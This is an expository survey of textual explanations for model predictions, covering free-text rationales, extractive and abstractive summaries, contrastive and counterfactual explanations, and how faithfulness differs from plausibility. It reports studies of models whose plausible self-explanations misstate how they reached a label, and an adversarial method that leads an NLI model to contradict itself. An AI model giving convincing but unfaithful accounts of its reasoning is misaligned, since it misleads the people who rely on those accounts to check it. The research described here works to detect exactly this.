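# Textual Explanations of Model Predictions: Free-Text Rationales, Summaries, Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanations

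## What it means to explain a prediction in words

A textual explanation of a model prediction is text that explains why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. Most research concerns classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam for an email. Modern classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of numerical parameters, and a person who inspects those parameters learns almost nothing about why one email went to the spam folder. Textual explanations are one way to address this problem. They range from a few marked words in the input to whole paragraphs. Researchers were training models to write explanations by 2016, and large language models now write them on request.

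### Classifiers and two common tasks

A classifier computes a probability for every label, written p(y | x) for label y and input x. The probabilities add up to one, and the label with the highest probability is the prediction. A language model that chooses from a list of labels also counts as a classifier. The probabilities matter for explanation because a change to the input can change them a lot without changing the predicted label.

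Most of the experiments use two tasks. One is natural language inference (NLI), in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, gives the simple example that "it rains heavily today" entails "it rains today". Such pairs usually come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015).

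In fact-checking, the input is a claim together with some evidence. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information, without knowing which sentence it came from. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label. Their agreement was good but well short of perfect (0.68, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), so even the "correct" label depends on human judgement. The task is similar to natural language inference, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, so refuted corresponds to contradiction.

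In an invented example, a classifier checks the claim "The bridge opened in 1932" against the evidence "Work began in 1930. The bridge opened to traffic in May 1934". It assigns a probability of 0.90 to refuted, 0.06 to supported and 0.04 to not enough information, so it labels the claim refuted.

### One prediction, six explanations

| Form | Explanation of the label "refuted" |
|---|---|
| Highlight | Claim: The bridge **opened** in **1932**. Evidence: Work began in 1930. The bridge **opened** to traffic in May **1934**. |
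| Free-text rationale | A bridge opens only once, and this one opened in 1934, so it cannot have opened in 1932. |
| Summary explanation | Construction started in 1930 and traffic began in 1934, two years after the date in the claim. |
| Contrastive explanation, against "supported" | The label is refuted rather than supported because the opening year in the evidence is 1934, not 1932. |
| Contrastive explanation, against "not enough information" | The label is refuted rather than not enough information because the evidence includes an opening date, and not only the date when work began. |
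| Counterfactual explanation | If the claim were "The bridge opened in 1934", the label would be supported. |

A highlight marks the words of the input that mattered for the prediction. It is formally a mask, a string of ones and zeros with one digit per word. Many highlights start out as a feature attribution, which gives each word a number for its influence on the prediction. The simplest way to get that number is to delete the word and run the classifier again. If deleting "1932" lowers the probability of refuted from 0.90 to 0.35, the word scores 0.55. The highlight keeps the words with the top scores. Other methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with small changes to a word's numerical representation. Still others fit a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, or average a word's contribution over many subsets of the text. Scores for single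 words don't capture that, in this example, neither year refutes anything without the other. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes methods that score pairs of words or phrases for this reason.

Even a perfect highlight leaves the reader to work out how the marked words lead to the label. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, makes the stronger claim that evidence alone does not explain. The free-text rationale supplies the missing step by adding the fact that a bridge opens only once, which is not in the input. The rationale is still incomplete, because it leaves unstated that 1932 and 1934 are different years and that May 1934 falls in 1934. Nobody would want those steps written out, and Tan argues that all everyday explanations leave out steps like these.

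The two contrastive explanations have the same fact (the label the model gave) but different foils (the alternative label). Changing the foil changes which part of the evidence is worth mentioning. Unlike the other explanations, the counterfactual can be checked directly, because anyone with access to the classifier can run it on the new claim and see whether the label changes.

The summary in the table condenses the evidence about the bridge. It could instead have condensed the feature attribution and described the classifier: "The years 1932 and 1934 had the most influence on the label."

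### Correct labels, human reasons and model reasons

In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations and found that they all address the question "why does this input have this label?" This can mean why the label is correct, why people would choose it, or why this particular model produced it.

Why the label is correct depends on facts about the bridge and the calendar, which would be the same if no classifier existed. Why people would choose it depends on the readers, who may simply notice that two years do not match. People are not always good at explaining either one. Tan quotes an annotator's explanation for an NLI pair whose premise describes bikers on a stone road with spectators watching, which obviously entails the hypothesis that there are bikers on a stone road. The annotator chose the right label but gave an irrelevant reason, that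 the spectators implied a bike competition. Tan also cites psychological research in which people's reports of how they reached a judgement were highly inaccurate.

The reason a model produced a particular label depends on its computation. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks et al. (2016) distinguished two kinds of explanation for image classifiers. "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes" is a justification, which shows how the picture fits the label. "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation" is an introspective explanation, which describes how the network reached the label. They chose to generate justifications because they thought people without expertise in computer vision would find these more useful.

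The free-text rationale in the table is a good justification for the label, but it may be quite wrong about how the classifier chose it, because a classifier can reach "refuted" without comparing any dates. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a widely used language network, on FEVER claims with the evidence removed. It labelled 61.7% of claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same label. Much of the signal came from the wording of the claims. Annotators often added a negation to make a true sentence false, and 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims were in claims labelled "refuted".

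That result shows only that a shortcut exists, since a model without evidence has nothing else to use. To test whether models with access to the evidence also use the shortcut, Schuster and colleagues built mirrored pairs. For the bridge, the mirrored pair would be the claim that it opened in 1934 with evidence that it opened in May 1932, which also refutes the claim. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs produces two supported cases. Each claim then occurs once with each label, so its wording doesn't help predict the label. The leading system from the FEVER competition scored 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted pairs and 58.7% on the mirrored set, where guessing gives 50%.

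Large language models can also reach a label using facts stored in their parameters during training. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on claims with and without evidence. On the FEVEROUS dataset, evidence raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 62% to 82%. On ClimateFEVER, a set of claims about climate change, it raised accuracy only from 83% to 84%. The ClimateFEVER figures somewhat exaggerate the role of stored knowledge, because the model's results for each label imply that always guessing the most common label would score around 70%. A model that gains so little from evidence might call the bridge claim refuted because its training text included the opening date. The rationale would then be correct about the bridge but wrong about how the model reached its label.

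### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction. Plausibility is how convincing and sensible the explanation seems to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers routinely conflated the two. Their definitions are now standard, and Lyu and colleagues build their survey on them. Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is whether the explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as spotting a wrong label.

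Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. A printout of all the model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If we instead asked the intended readers which words they would rely on, and gave them their own answer as the explanation of the model, they would find it entirely plausible even though it had no connection with the model.

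An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking marks and make better decisions, although the marks reveal nothing about which words the model used. Conversely, an explanation can meet the usual definition of faithfulness and still mislead. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines two-part models in which a selector picks words and a predictor assigns a label from those words alone. Other researchers had accepted such highlights as faithful because the predictor receives nothing else. But training can also produce a selector that decides the label itself and encodes it in the positions of the marked words, for instance early words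 for one label and late words for the other. A separate network that received only the positions recovered one such model's decisions on film reviews 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This does not prove that the predictor used the positions, but a reader who takes the marked words as the model's reasons could be badly misled.

An explanation's usefulness also depends on who reads it. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), whether a text counts as an explanation depends on how it interacts with the reader's knowledge and goals and with the situation. The bridge counterfactual might be what a developer needs for debugging but of little interest to a journalist who wants to know when the bridge opened.

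Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not match how the model works. In the bridge example, a fact-checker would face a milder version of this problem. After reading the rationale, they would expect the system to compare dates, so they would still trust it for a bridge that opened last month, whose date the model could not have stored.

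### Why the wording cannot settle faithfulness

Suppose two classifiers both label the bridge claim refuted, and both come with the free-text rationale from the table. The first classifier compares the years, while the second ignores the evidence and relies on a stored fact. The rationale is faithful only to the first. Reading the rationale alone therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Faithfulness is a relation between a text and a computation, so a test of it has to involve the computation.

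Jacovi and Goldberg draw two practical rules from this. First, people should not rate faithfulness, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Second, the evaluation should not use correct labels, because a method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and a comparison with the correct answer shifts the evaluation back towards what people find sensible. An explanation's looking odd also does not show that it is unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues note that if a highlight for a film review marks "the" and "a" instead of "awesome", the highlight may be unfaithful, or the model may really depend on those words.

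There is a deeper difficulty, which is that nobody has a settled account of what a model's "reasoning process" is or when two of them are the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests quietly relied on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar.
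- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

They list these without endorsing them, and all three are doubtful. Lyu and colleagues answer the first with sorting algorithms, which return identical lists by quite different steps. They answer the second with two photographs of cats, which a model might recognise by body shape in one and ear shape in the other. The bridge example contradicts the third, since the effect of "1932" depends entirely on the presence of "1934". Tests built on these assumptions can still be informative, but a failed test may reflect a false assumption rather than an unfaithful explanation.

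### A matter of degree

An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what happened in the network. Jacovi and Goldberg infer that, for any method, researchers who look for inputs where the explanation doesn't match the model's process will find them. If faithfulness were all or nothing, every method would fail, and the criterion couldn't help anyone choose between them. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given group of similar inputs. For example, "The classifier compares the years" might describe a classifier's behaviour well on claims with four-digit dates but poorly on claims that say "the early thirties".

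This leaves open what to measure, and two works from 2026 give different answers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness for feature attributions relative to a model, a set of changes to its input or internal state, and a tolerance ξ. The attribution has to predict the effect of each change to within ξ. If it predicts that removing "1932" will lower the probability of refuted by 0.55 and the actual fall is 0.50, it passes at a tolerance of 0.1 and fails at 0.01. Training must also have prepared the model for these kinds of changes. Otherwise the classifier may be reacting to the unfamiliar form of a claim with a missing word rather than to the loss of the year. The tolerance makes faithfulness pass or fail again, but the threshold is at least explicit.

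*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, and measures faithfulness by the gain in the observer's accuracy. This differs from the appeal to usefulness that Jacovi and Goldberg rejected, which measured how well people do their own task with the model's help. Random punctuation marks would not help an observer predict how the classifier responds to a new date.

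### Who writes the explanation

An explanation can draw only on information available to its author. A separate system that receives only the claim, the evidence and the label "refuted" would write the same sentence for every classifier that gave that label, whether the classifier compared dates, reacted to a negation or relied on a stored fact. Such a system can justify the label, but its explanation would match a particular classifier's process only by luck. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that training a generator on human-written explanations favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

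A self-explanation comes from the same model that made the prediction, which may write the reason before or after the label. Because the same parameters produce both, the explanation can draw on the information behind the prediction, but it may still leave that information out. People arguably have privileged access to their own minds, yet they too can misstate their reasons. Tan cites research on admissions decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences that were really based on race. Jacovi and Goldberg would treat any claim that explanations are faithful by design as unproven until someone tests it.

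Some outside systems have access to the predictor's internal state. In a natural language autoencoder, a method Anthropic introduced in 2026, one copy of a language model turns an activation (the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one layer) into a short English description. A second copy turns the description back into numbers, and training rewards a close match with the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can pass this test by identifying the state without describing it accurately, much as a catalogue number identifies a bridge without describing it. In one experiment they discuss, researchers edited a description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized" and altered the model's state to match, and the model's choices changed. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the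 choice. But the edit would have had the same effect whether the state held a belief about rewards, a record of the task instructions or just a leaning towards certain outputs, and the English description does not show which.

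## Free-text rationales: how models come to write reasons

The most direct way to get a model to write reasons is to train it on reasons that people have written. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected them for the whole Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk received a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, and explained why the label was correct. In one neutral pair, the premise describes a woman standing behind a laughing child in a swing, and the hypothesis describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The worker wrote: "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

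The workers first highlighted the words they considered essential, and their explanation had to reuse at least half of them. For a contradiction they had to highlight words in both sentences, while for a neutral pair they were allowed to highlight words only in the hypothesis. The web page rejected very short explanations and copies of either sentence, but many workers still pasted the sentences into a frame such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". The researchers searched for these frames and had 11% of the explanations rewritten. In a sample of 1,000 that they graded by hand, the final error rate was about 10% overall but nearly 20% for entailment, where the hypothesis often repeats part of the premise and leaves little to explain.

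No classifier was involved, so these are reasons why a label is correct, not reasons why a model chose it.

### The first e-SNLI models

Camburu and colleagues built their models on an existing network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. One model predicted the label and then generated an explanation that began with the label word. They trained it to minimise a weighted sum of the label and explanation errors, α·L(label) + (1 − α)·L(explanation), with α = 0.6. Two other models wrote the explanation first, and a separately trained network then assigned a label from the explanation alone. One of these two also had an attention mechanism, which gave the generator access to individual input words at every step.

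| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01% | none written |
| Label, then explanation | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation, then label | 81.59% | 49.80% |
| Explanation, then label, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The last column comes from the researchers' own grading of the first 100 test cases, counting only those where the label was right. The results seem to favour explaining first, but the models also differ in other ways. The researchers tuned the label-first model for label accuracy and the others for explanation quality, and attention alone accounts for the last 14 points.

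A model trained on the hypothesis alone got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations. Shortcuts in the wording are therefore much less useful for explanations than for labels. This is encouraging, but a model that gives a correct explanation may still have used a shortcut to choose the label, because a network can learn to do the two tasks in different ways.

### Three orderings

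Write x for the input, y for the label and z for the explanation. Sun sets out three ways to produce y and z:

- **Predict then explain:** p(y | x) · p(z | x, y)
- **Explain then predict:** p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)
- **Joint generation:** p(z, y | x)

The methods differ in which network computes each factor and what passes from one to the other. The formulas alone do not distinguish them, because by the chain rule of probability any joint distribution p(z, y | x) can be factored in either of the first two ways.

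When one network predicts and a separate one explains, the explainer receives only the input and the label. In the bridge example, it does not receive the probability of 0.90, so it would give the same explanation if the classifier had only narrowly predicted "refuted". The explainer in the label-first e-SNLI model receives slightly more, because it shares sentence representations with the classifier, but it still has no access to the layers that turn those representations into a label.

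In a system that explains first, the generator receives only the claim and the evidence. The system has not yet output a label, so the generator cannot be given one to justify. The predictor then receives the explanation and usually the input as well, in which case it can ignore the explanation and predict from the input alone. The e-SNLI models prevented this by using p(y | z) instead of p(y | x, z), so that the input could affect the label only through the explanation.

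In joint generation, one network writes both the label and the explanation, normally as a single sequence of words. This self-explanation can draw on the internal state that produced the label but need not reflect it. An explanation written after the label cannot influence it, while one written before the label is a chain of thought. Terminology varies. The survey *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) reserves "explain-then-predict" for systems whose predictor receives only the explanation, so it puts chain of thought in a different category.

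### Does explaining first guarantee faithfulness?

The argument for explaining first is that if the predictor uses the explanation, the explanation is part of the process that produces the label. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann et al., 2019) provides good evidence that labels can depend on explanations in this way. It introduced CoS-E, a dataset of human explanations for multiple-choice questions about common sense, such as what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The researchers trained GPT, an early language model, to write an explanation from the question and answer options, then gave the question and explanation to BERT. This raised BERT's accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6% on the first version of the questions, which had three options. When the researchers put misleading explanations into 50 examples, accuracy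 fell from 60% to 30%. The benefit of generated explanations disappeared on a harder version with five options, where BERT scored 55.7% with them and 56.7% without.

But a label can depend on the text of an explanation without depending on the reason it gives. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, point out that a generator trained to explain the correct label must first predict that label. It can then convey the label through the sentence's form. Explanations in e-SNLI tend to follow "X implies Y" for entailment, "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs and "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradictions. Camburu and colleagues found that a network could recover the label from a human explanation alone 96.83% of the time. If the generator writes "A bridge cannot open in 1932 and 1934 simultaneously", the predictor could answer "refuted" from the words "cannot" and "simultaneously"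 alone, and would then give the same answer if both years were wrong.

Kumar and Talukdar tried to prevent this with three generators, each of which always writes an explanation supporting its own label. A classifier then receives all three explanations, along with the premise and hypothesis, and picks a label. To test whether the classifier used the explanations' content, they replaced each explanation with a random one for the same label from another example. Accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the content hardly mattered. They then retrained the classifier with mismatched explanations as negative examples, and its accuracy on the same test fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, which is close to guessing among three labels. The retraining targeted exactly the kind of mismatch used in the test, which makes this result less impressive. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that the system could have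 learned other shortcuts.

A model can also settle on the label in advance without the rationale's form giving it away. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this problem for highlights, using an invented review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. A selector might choose a negative label because of the word "Iran", then pass only "disappointed" to the predictor, having learned in training that this word produces the same label. The predictor does use "disappointed", but the reader never learns that "Iran" determined the label. A free-text generator could do the same by writing a sensible sentence that leads the predictor to the label it had already chosen.

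Withholding the input from the predictor also lowers its accuracy. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained networks to answer the harder CoS-E questions from human explanations. Accuracy was 68.6% when the network received only the explanation and the answer options, and 80.8% when it also received the question. The explanation for the hamburger question, that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time, makes much more sense next to the question. A designer therefore has to either hide the question and lose accuracy, or show it and let the predictor choose a label without using the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that such pipelines suit these tasks poorly, and instead tested how closely labels and rationales are linked inside joint models.

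I see explaining first as a useful constraint on a system because it makes some unfaithful explanations harder to produce, though it cannot rule them out.

### Making a model contradict itself

The e-SNLI model with attention explains first and hides the input from its predictor, so it is about as constrained as these systems get. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, showed that it would still write contradictory explanations for similar inputs. Their procedure had four steps:

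1. Train a second network to work backwards, from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis that would fit them.
2. Take an explanation that the original model has written and build statements that contradict it, either by deleting a "not" or by moving its contents into another label's template. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. Give each contradictory statement to the backwards network, with the original premise, to get a new hypothesis.
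4. Run the original model on the premise and the new hypothesis, and check whether its explanation exactly matches one of the contradictory statements.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment, with the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. For "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction, with the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside.

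From 9,824 test examples, the researchers found 1,044 contradictory pairs, 540 of them distinct. They checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases and a success rate of about 4.5%. The true number of contradictions is probably higher, because the search counted only exact matches with a few kinds of opposite. But the researchers found none when they searched by hand, so the model may rarely contradict itself on inputs not designed to make it do so.

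A contradictory pair does not prove that either explanation is unfaithful. The model might have associated snowboarding with the outdoors on one input and not on the other, in which case both explanations would be accurate and the error would be in the decision. In this model, the false sentence certainly produced the wrong label, because the predictor had no other input. But it is unknown why the generator produced that sentence. It may have relied on a false association about snowboarding, or it may have favored "contradiction" for some unrelated reason and generated a sentence to match.

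### From trained explainers to explanations on request

These systems needed special architectures and hundreds of thousands of human explanations, but both requirements soon disappeared. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used T5, a language model that handles every task by turning one text into another. They added the word "explain" to the input and trained the model to output the label followed by a reason, as in "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". The largest version labelled 92.3% of e-SNLI pairs correctly. Human raters judged that 90 of 100 of its explanations supported the label, compared with 78 of 100 explanations from the dataset.

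That comparison reflects the dataset as much as the model. On CoS-E, raters accepted 30% of the model's explanations and 16% of the human ones. One worker's explanation for why people fill a printer with ink was "health complications". The model's explanations also matched the wording of the datasets more closely than the researchers' own explanations did. Narang and colleagues inferred that the model had learned the annotators' quirks and did not necessarily explain better than people. They also warned that its explanations might sound reasonable without giving the real causes of its predictions.

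The model needed few human explanations to learn from. When the researchers kept all the e-SNLI labels but only 100 of the explanations, the model's explanations still overlapped more with the human ones than the best earlier system's did. They also trained it on a broader NLI dataset that had labels but no explanations, and raters accepted 82% of the explanations it wrote for that dataset. The model had probably gained most of its ability to write reasons from general training on web text, and the human explanations mainly showed it what kind of text to produce.

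Few-shot prompting removed the training step. The user puts a few solved examples with explanations into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested this with 32 e-SNLI examples on OpenAI models of the time. Explaining before giving the label lowered InstructGPT's score from 56.8% without explanations to 41.8%, but raised the score of the stronger text-davinci-002 from 69.1% to 75.6%. When the models explained after the label, they scored 59.4% and 69.4%, respectively.

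Ye and Durrett also wrote simple puzzles for which a program could check every explanation. In one, the model had to say who hangs out with a student, given a list of people, their jobs and their friends. When InstructGPT answered first, 95% of its explanations supported its answer, but only 52% matched the facts in the puzzle. When it explained first, 73% matched the facts, but the answer followed from the explanation only 65% of the time.

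Today's instruction-tuned models, trained to follow many kinds of requests, will explain a label without any examples. The number of human explanations used for the task has fallen from about 549,000 in the e-SNLI training set to as few as 100 for T5, then 32 in a prompt, and now none. Models no longer learn from annotators how to explain this task, including which details to mention and which template goes with which label. They still learn what explanations sound like from human writing in their general training data and from the examples used in instruction tuning.

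The change did not reduce faithfulness, because the annotators never knew how a model had reached its label. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that truly faithful explanations are not available as training data, so researchers who want to train for faithfulness have to construct substitutes.

### Do explanations in a prompt improve predictions?

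Explanations can also serve as input. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) compared prompt examples with explanations written by human annotators, by the model itself, or by GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini as an outside explainer. They tested GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B, all well behind the current frontier. Each prompt contained six questions that the model had previously answered wrongly, now with correct answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models, for randomly chosen examples.

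| Task | No explanations | Self-written | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| NLI (e-SNLI) | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causal judgement | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| Maths word problems | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 |

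Dhaini and colleagues conclude that explanations often help, especially those from an outside model, but the averages suggest a narrower conclusion. The large gains are on sarcasm and logic. On NLI, even human explanations added almost nothing, and those from o3-mini lowered the score by nearly 12 points. Some of the gains may also come from prompting the model to write out its reasoning, regardless of what the examples say. With no examples at all, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the logic task from 51.6% to 80.6%. On the maths problems, the same request gave 80.9%, higher than any of the prompts in the table.

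The content of the explanations matters, at least partly. The researchers shuffled explanations among examples of the same task. Compared with correctly matched explanations, this lowered accuracy on e-SNLI by about 11 points for human explanations and 16 for those from GPT-4o-mini. Explanations from a different task lowered accuracy on all six tasks, but by only 7.5 points on average.

To find out whether faithful explanations help more, the researchers scored the self-written explanations with two automatic measures. One combines three tests of how the explanation relates to the model's answers. The other involves editing the explanation to support a different answer and checking whether the model's answer changes to match. Picking the highest-scoring explanations raised average accuracy by about 1 point over random choice under either measure, and picking the lowest-scoring ones reduced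 it by about 4 points.

This apparent small advantage for faithfulness depends heavily on the maths problems. Averaged over the other five tasks, the highest-scoring explanations under the combined measure made almost no difference (−0.3 points). Under the editing measure, the lowest-scoring explanations produced a gain of 2.8 points, compared with 1.1 for the highest-scoring ones. Choosing explanations by score also changes which questions appear in the prompt, so these differences may not come from the explanations.

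It is also unclear what faithfulness means in this setting. The model had answered all of these questions wrongly, and the researchers then had it write a new explanation for the correct answer. That explanation cannot describe how the model reached its original answer. In roughly half of all cases, the two measures disagreed about whether an explanation was faithful.

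## Summaries as explanations: condensing evidence and condensing attributions

Readers can compare a summary explanation with its source, which is either the evidence or a feature attribution. A free-text rationale usually has no such source. A summary can match either source perfectly, but in the bridge example only the attribution describes the classifier, since the evidence is about the bridge.

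### Condensing a fact-checker's report

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) were the first to generate explanations for fact-checking verdicts, in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*. They used about 12,700 statements from LIAR-PLUS, a dataset built from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has one of six labels, from "true" to "pants on fire", and a report averaging 904 words. It also has a justification, averaging 89 words, taken from the journalist's own summary at the end of the report. The dataset's creators had removed sentences that gave the label away.

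The researchers treated explanation as a matter of choosing sentences from the report. Nobody had marked which sentences explained the verdict, so they had to construct targets. For each report, a program picked four sentences, the average length of a justification, that together had the highest ROUGE-2 overlap with the journalist's version. ROUGE-2 measures how many two-word sequences two texts share. The researchers then trained three models based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT:

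1. The extractor reads the claim and the report, gives each sentence a probability of being a target, and outputs the top four.
2. The verdict model reads the same text and predicts one of the six labels.
3. The joint model does both. Each task has its own layers, but learned weights let it draw on the other's. Training minimises 0.9·L(explanation) + 0.1·L(verdict). The unequal weights bring the two errors to roughly the same scale.

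The table gives the test results. Macro F1 is an accuracy score averaged over the six labels, with a maximum of 1.

| Text or model | Verdict (macro F1) | Explanation (ROUGE-2) |
|---|---|---|
| First four sentences of the report | – | 6.96 |
| Separate models | 0.313 | 13.51 |
| Joint model | 0.323 | 12.90 |
| The four target sentences | 0.300 | 22.23 |
| The journalist's justification | 0.443 | – |

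Joint training improved the verdicts slightly and made the explanations slightly less like the journalists'. The last two rows are more informative. A verdict model given only the target sentences did a little worse than one given the whole report, so the sentences closest to the justification leave out information that helps predict the verdict. A model given the justification itself did far better, probably because the journalist had already worked out what the evidence implied.

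The method is also limited in practice because it needs a finished fact-checking article, which exists only after somebody has checked the claim, as Truong and Tian (2026) point out in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*.

### Overlap with journalists and quality of explanation

ROUGE-2 measures shared wording, which is a poor guide to shared meaning. If the journalist wrote "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1934", then "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1932" shares six of its seven two-word sequences with the original despite giving the wrong year. "Cars first crossed it in 1934" is correct but shares none.

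Extracted sentences seldom contain errors like that, but they can match the wrong part of a justification. One claim in LIAR-PLUS was that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The text that LIAR-PLUS treats as the justification mostly repeats the claim, and so do the sentences that the separately trained extractor chose. The joint model had a lower ROUGE score, but it included the sentence reporting that 699,924 trial modifications, slightly more than half, had been cancelled. That sentence is much more useful, although it doesn't explain why PolitiFact chose "half-true" over "true".

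The joint model also ranked better than the separate extractor in human evaluation. Three annotators ranked the explanations of 40 claims, with 1 as the best rank. On overall quality, the joint model's average rank was 1.90, compared with 2.03 for the separate extractor and 1.58 for the journalists. On coverage of the important points, the average ranks were 1.68, 1.89 and 1.48. But agreement between annotators was low (0.32 and 0.26, where 1 is full agreement), and one of the three slightly preferred the separate extractor overall.

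In a second test, pairs of annotators read an explanation and judged whether the claim was true or false. Both gave the correct answer for 30% of the joint model's explanations and 24% of the separate extractor's. With about 80 explanations from each system, the difference is only five explanations. Closer overlap clearly did not produce better explanations here, but there is only weak evidence that joint training did.

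A more basic limitation of the second test is that "correct" meant PolitiFact's label, not the model's. The model's macro F1 was only 0.32, so the two must often have differed. A reader could therefore receive the label "false" with four sentences that PolitiFact had used to argue for "mostly true". Atanasova and colleagues suggest that joint training made the explanations reflect what the verdict requires, but the verdict part of the model still takes the whole report as input and need not rely on the four chosen sentences.

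### Coherence without a classifier

Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, separated prediction from explanation. They built PUBHEALTH, a dataset of 11,832 claims with explanations by journalists. Their classifier reads the five sentences of an article most similar to the claim, and the best version labelled 69.7% of claims correctly. A second model writes an abstractive summary of the whole article. It does not receive the classifier's label, so it would write the same explanation whether the classifier was right or wrong.

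Because ROUGE gives an incomplete picture of quality, Kotonya and Toni defined three properties in terms of entailment:

- **Strong global coherence:** every sentence of the explanation entails the claim.
- **Weak global coherence:** no sentence of the explanation contradicts the claim.
- **Local coherence:** no two sentences of the explanation contradict each other.

Strong and weak global coherence work badly for false claims, because the explanation of a false claim ought to contradict it. If a claim gave the wrong opening date for a bridge, the explanatory sentence "The bridge opened in May 1934" would violate both. Kotonya and Toni therefore counted such contradictions as neutral. This lets explanations of false claims satisfy weak global coherence, but not strong global coherence.

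Five annotators judged the explanations of 25 claims, and three NLI models judged the whole test set. For strong global coherence, the annotators accepted 77% of the journalists' explanations and the NLI models accepted less than 9%. Kotonya and Toni concluded that NLI models could substitute for people on the other two properties, but their figures for weak global coherence don't really support this. The annotators accepted 98% of the journalists' explanations but only 77% of those from the summariser trained on health claims. That drop of over 20 points comes from a small sample, but the NLI models showed almost no difference between the two sets, with scores between 76% and 90% depending on the model.

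Even a perfect measure of coherence would only compare one text with another. A summary could have all three properties even if the classifier had chosen its label at random.

### Articles written towards a verdict

Large language models now write much longer justifications, usually for a verdict they are given. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) introduced QRAFT, in which copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini plan, write and edit an article from a claim, a verdict and a set of evidence. Professional fact-checkers rated articles on 12 climate claims. QRAFT's articles averaged 3.25 out of 5 for fitness to publish, while the human-written articles averaged 4.83.

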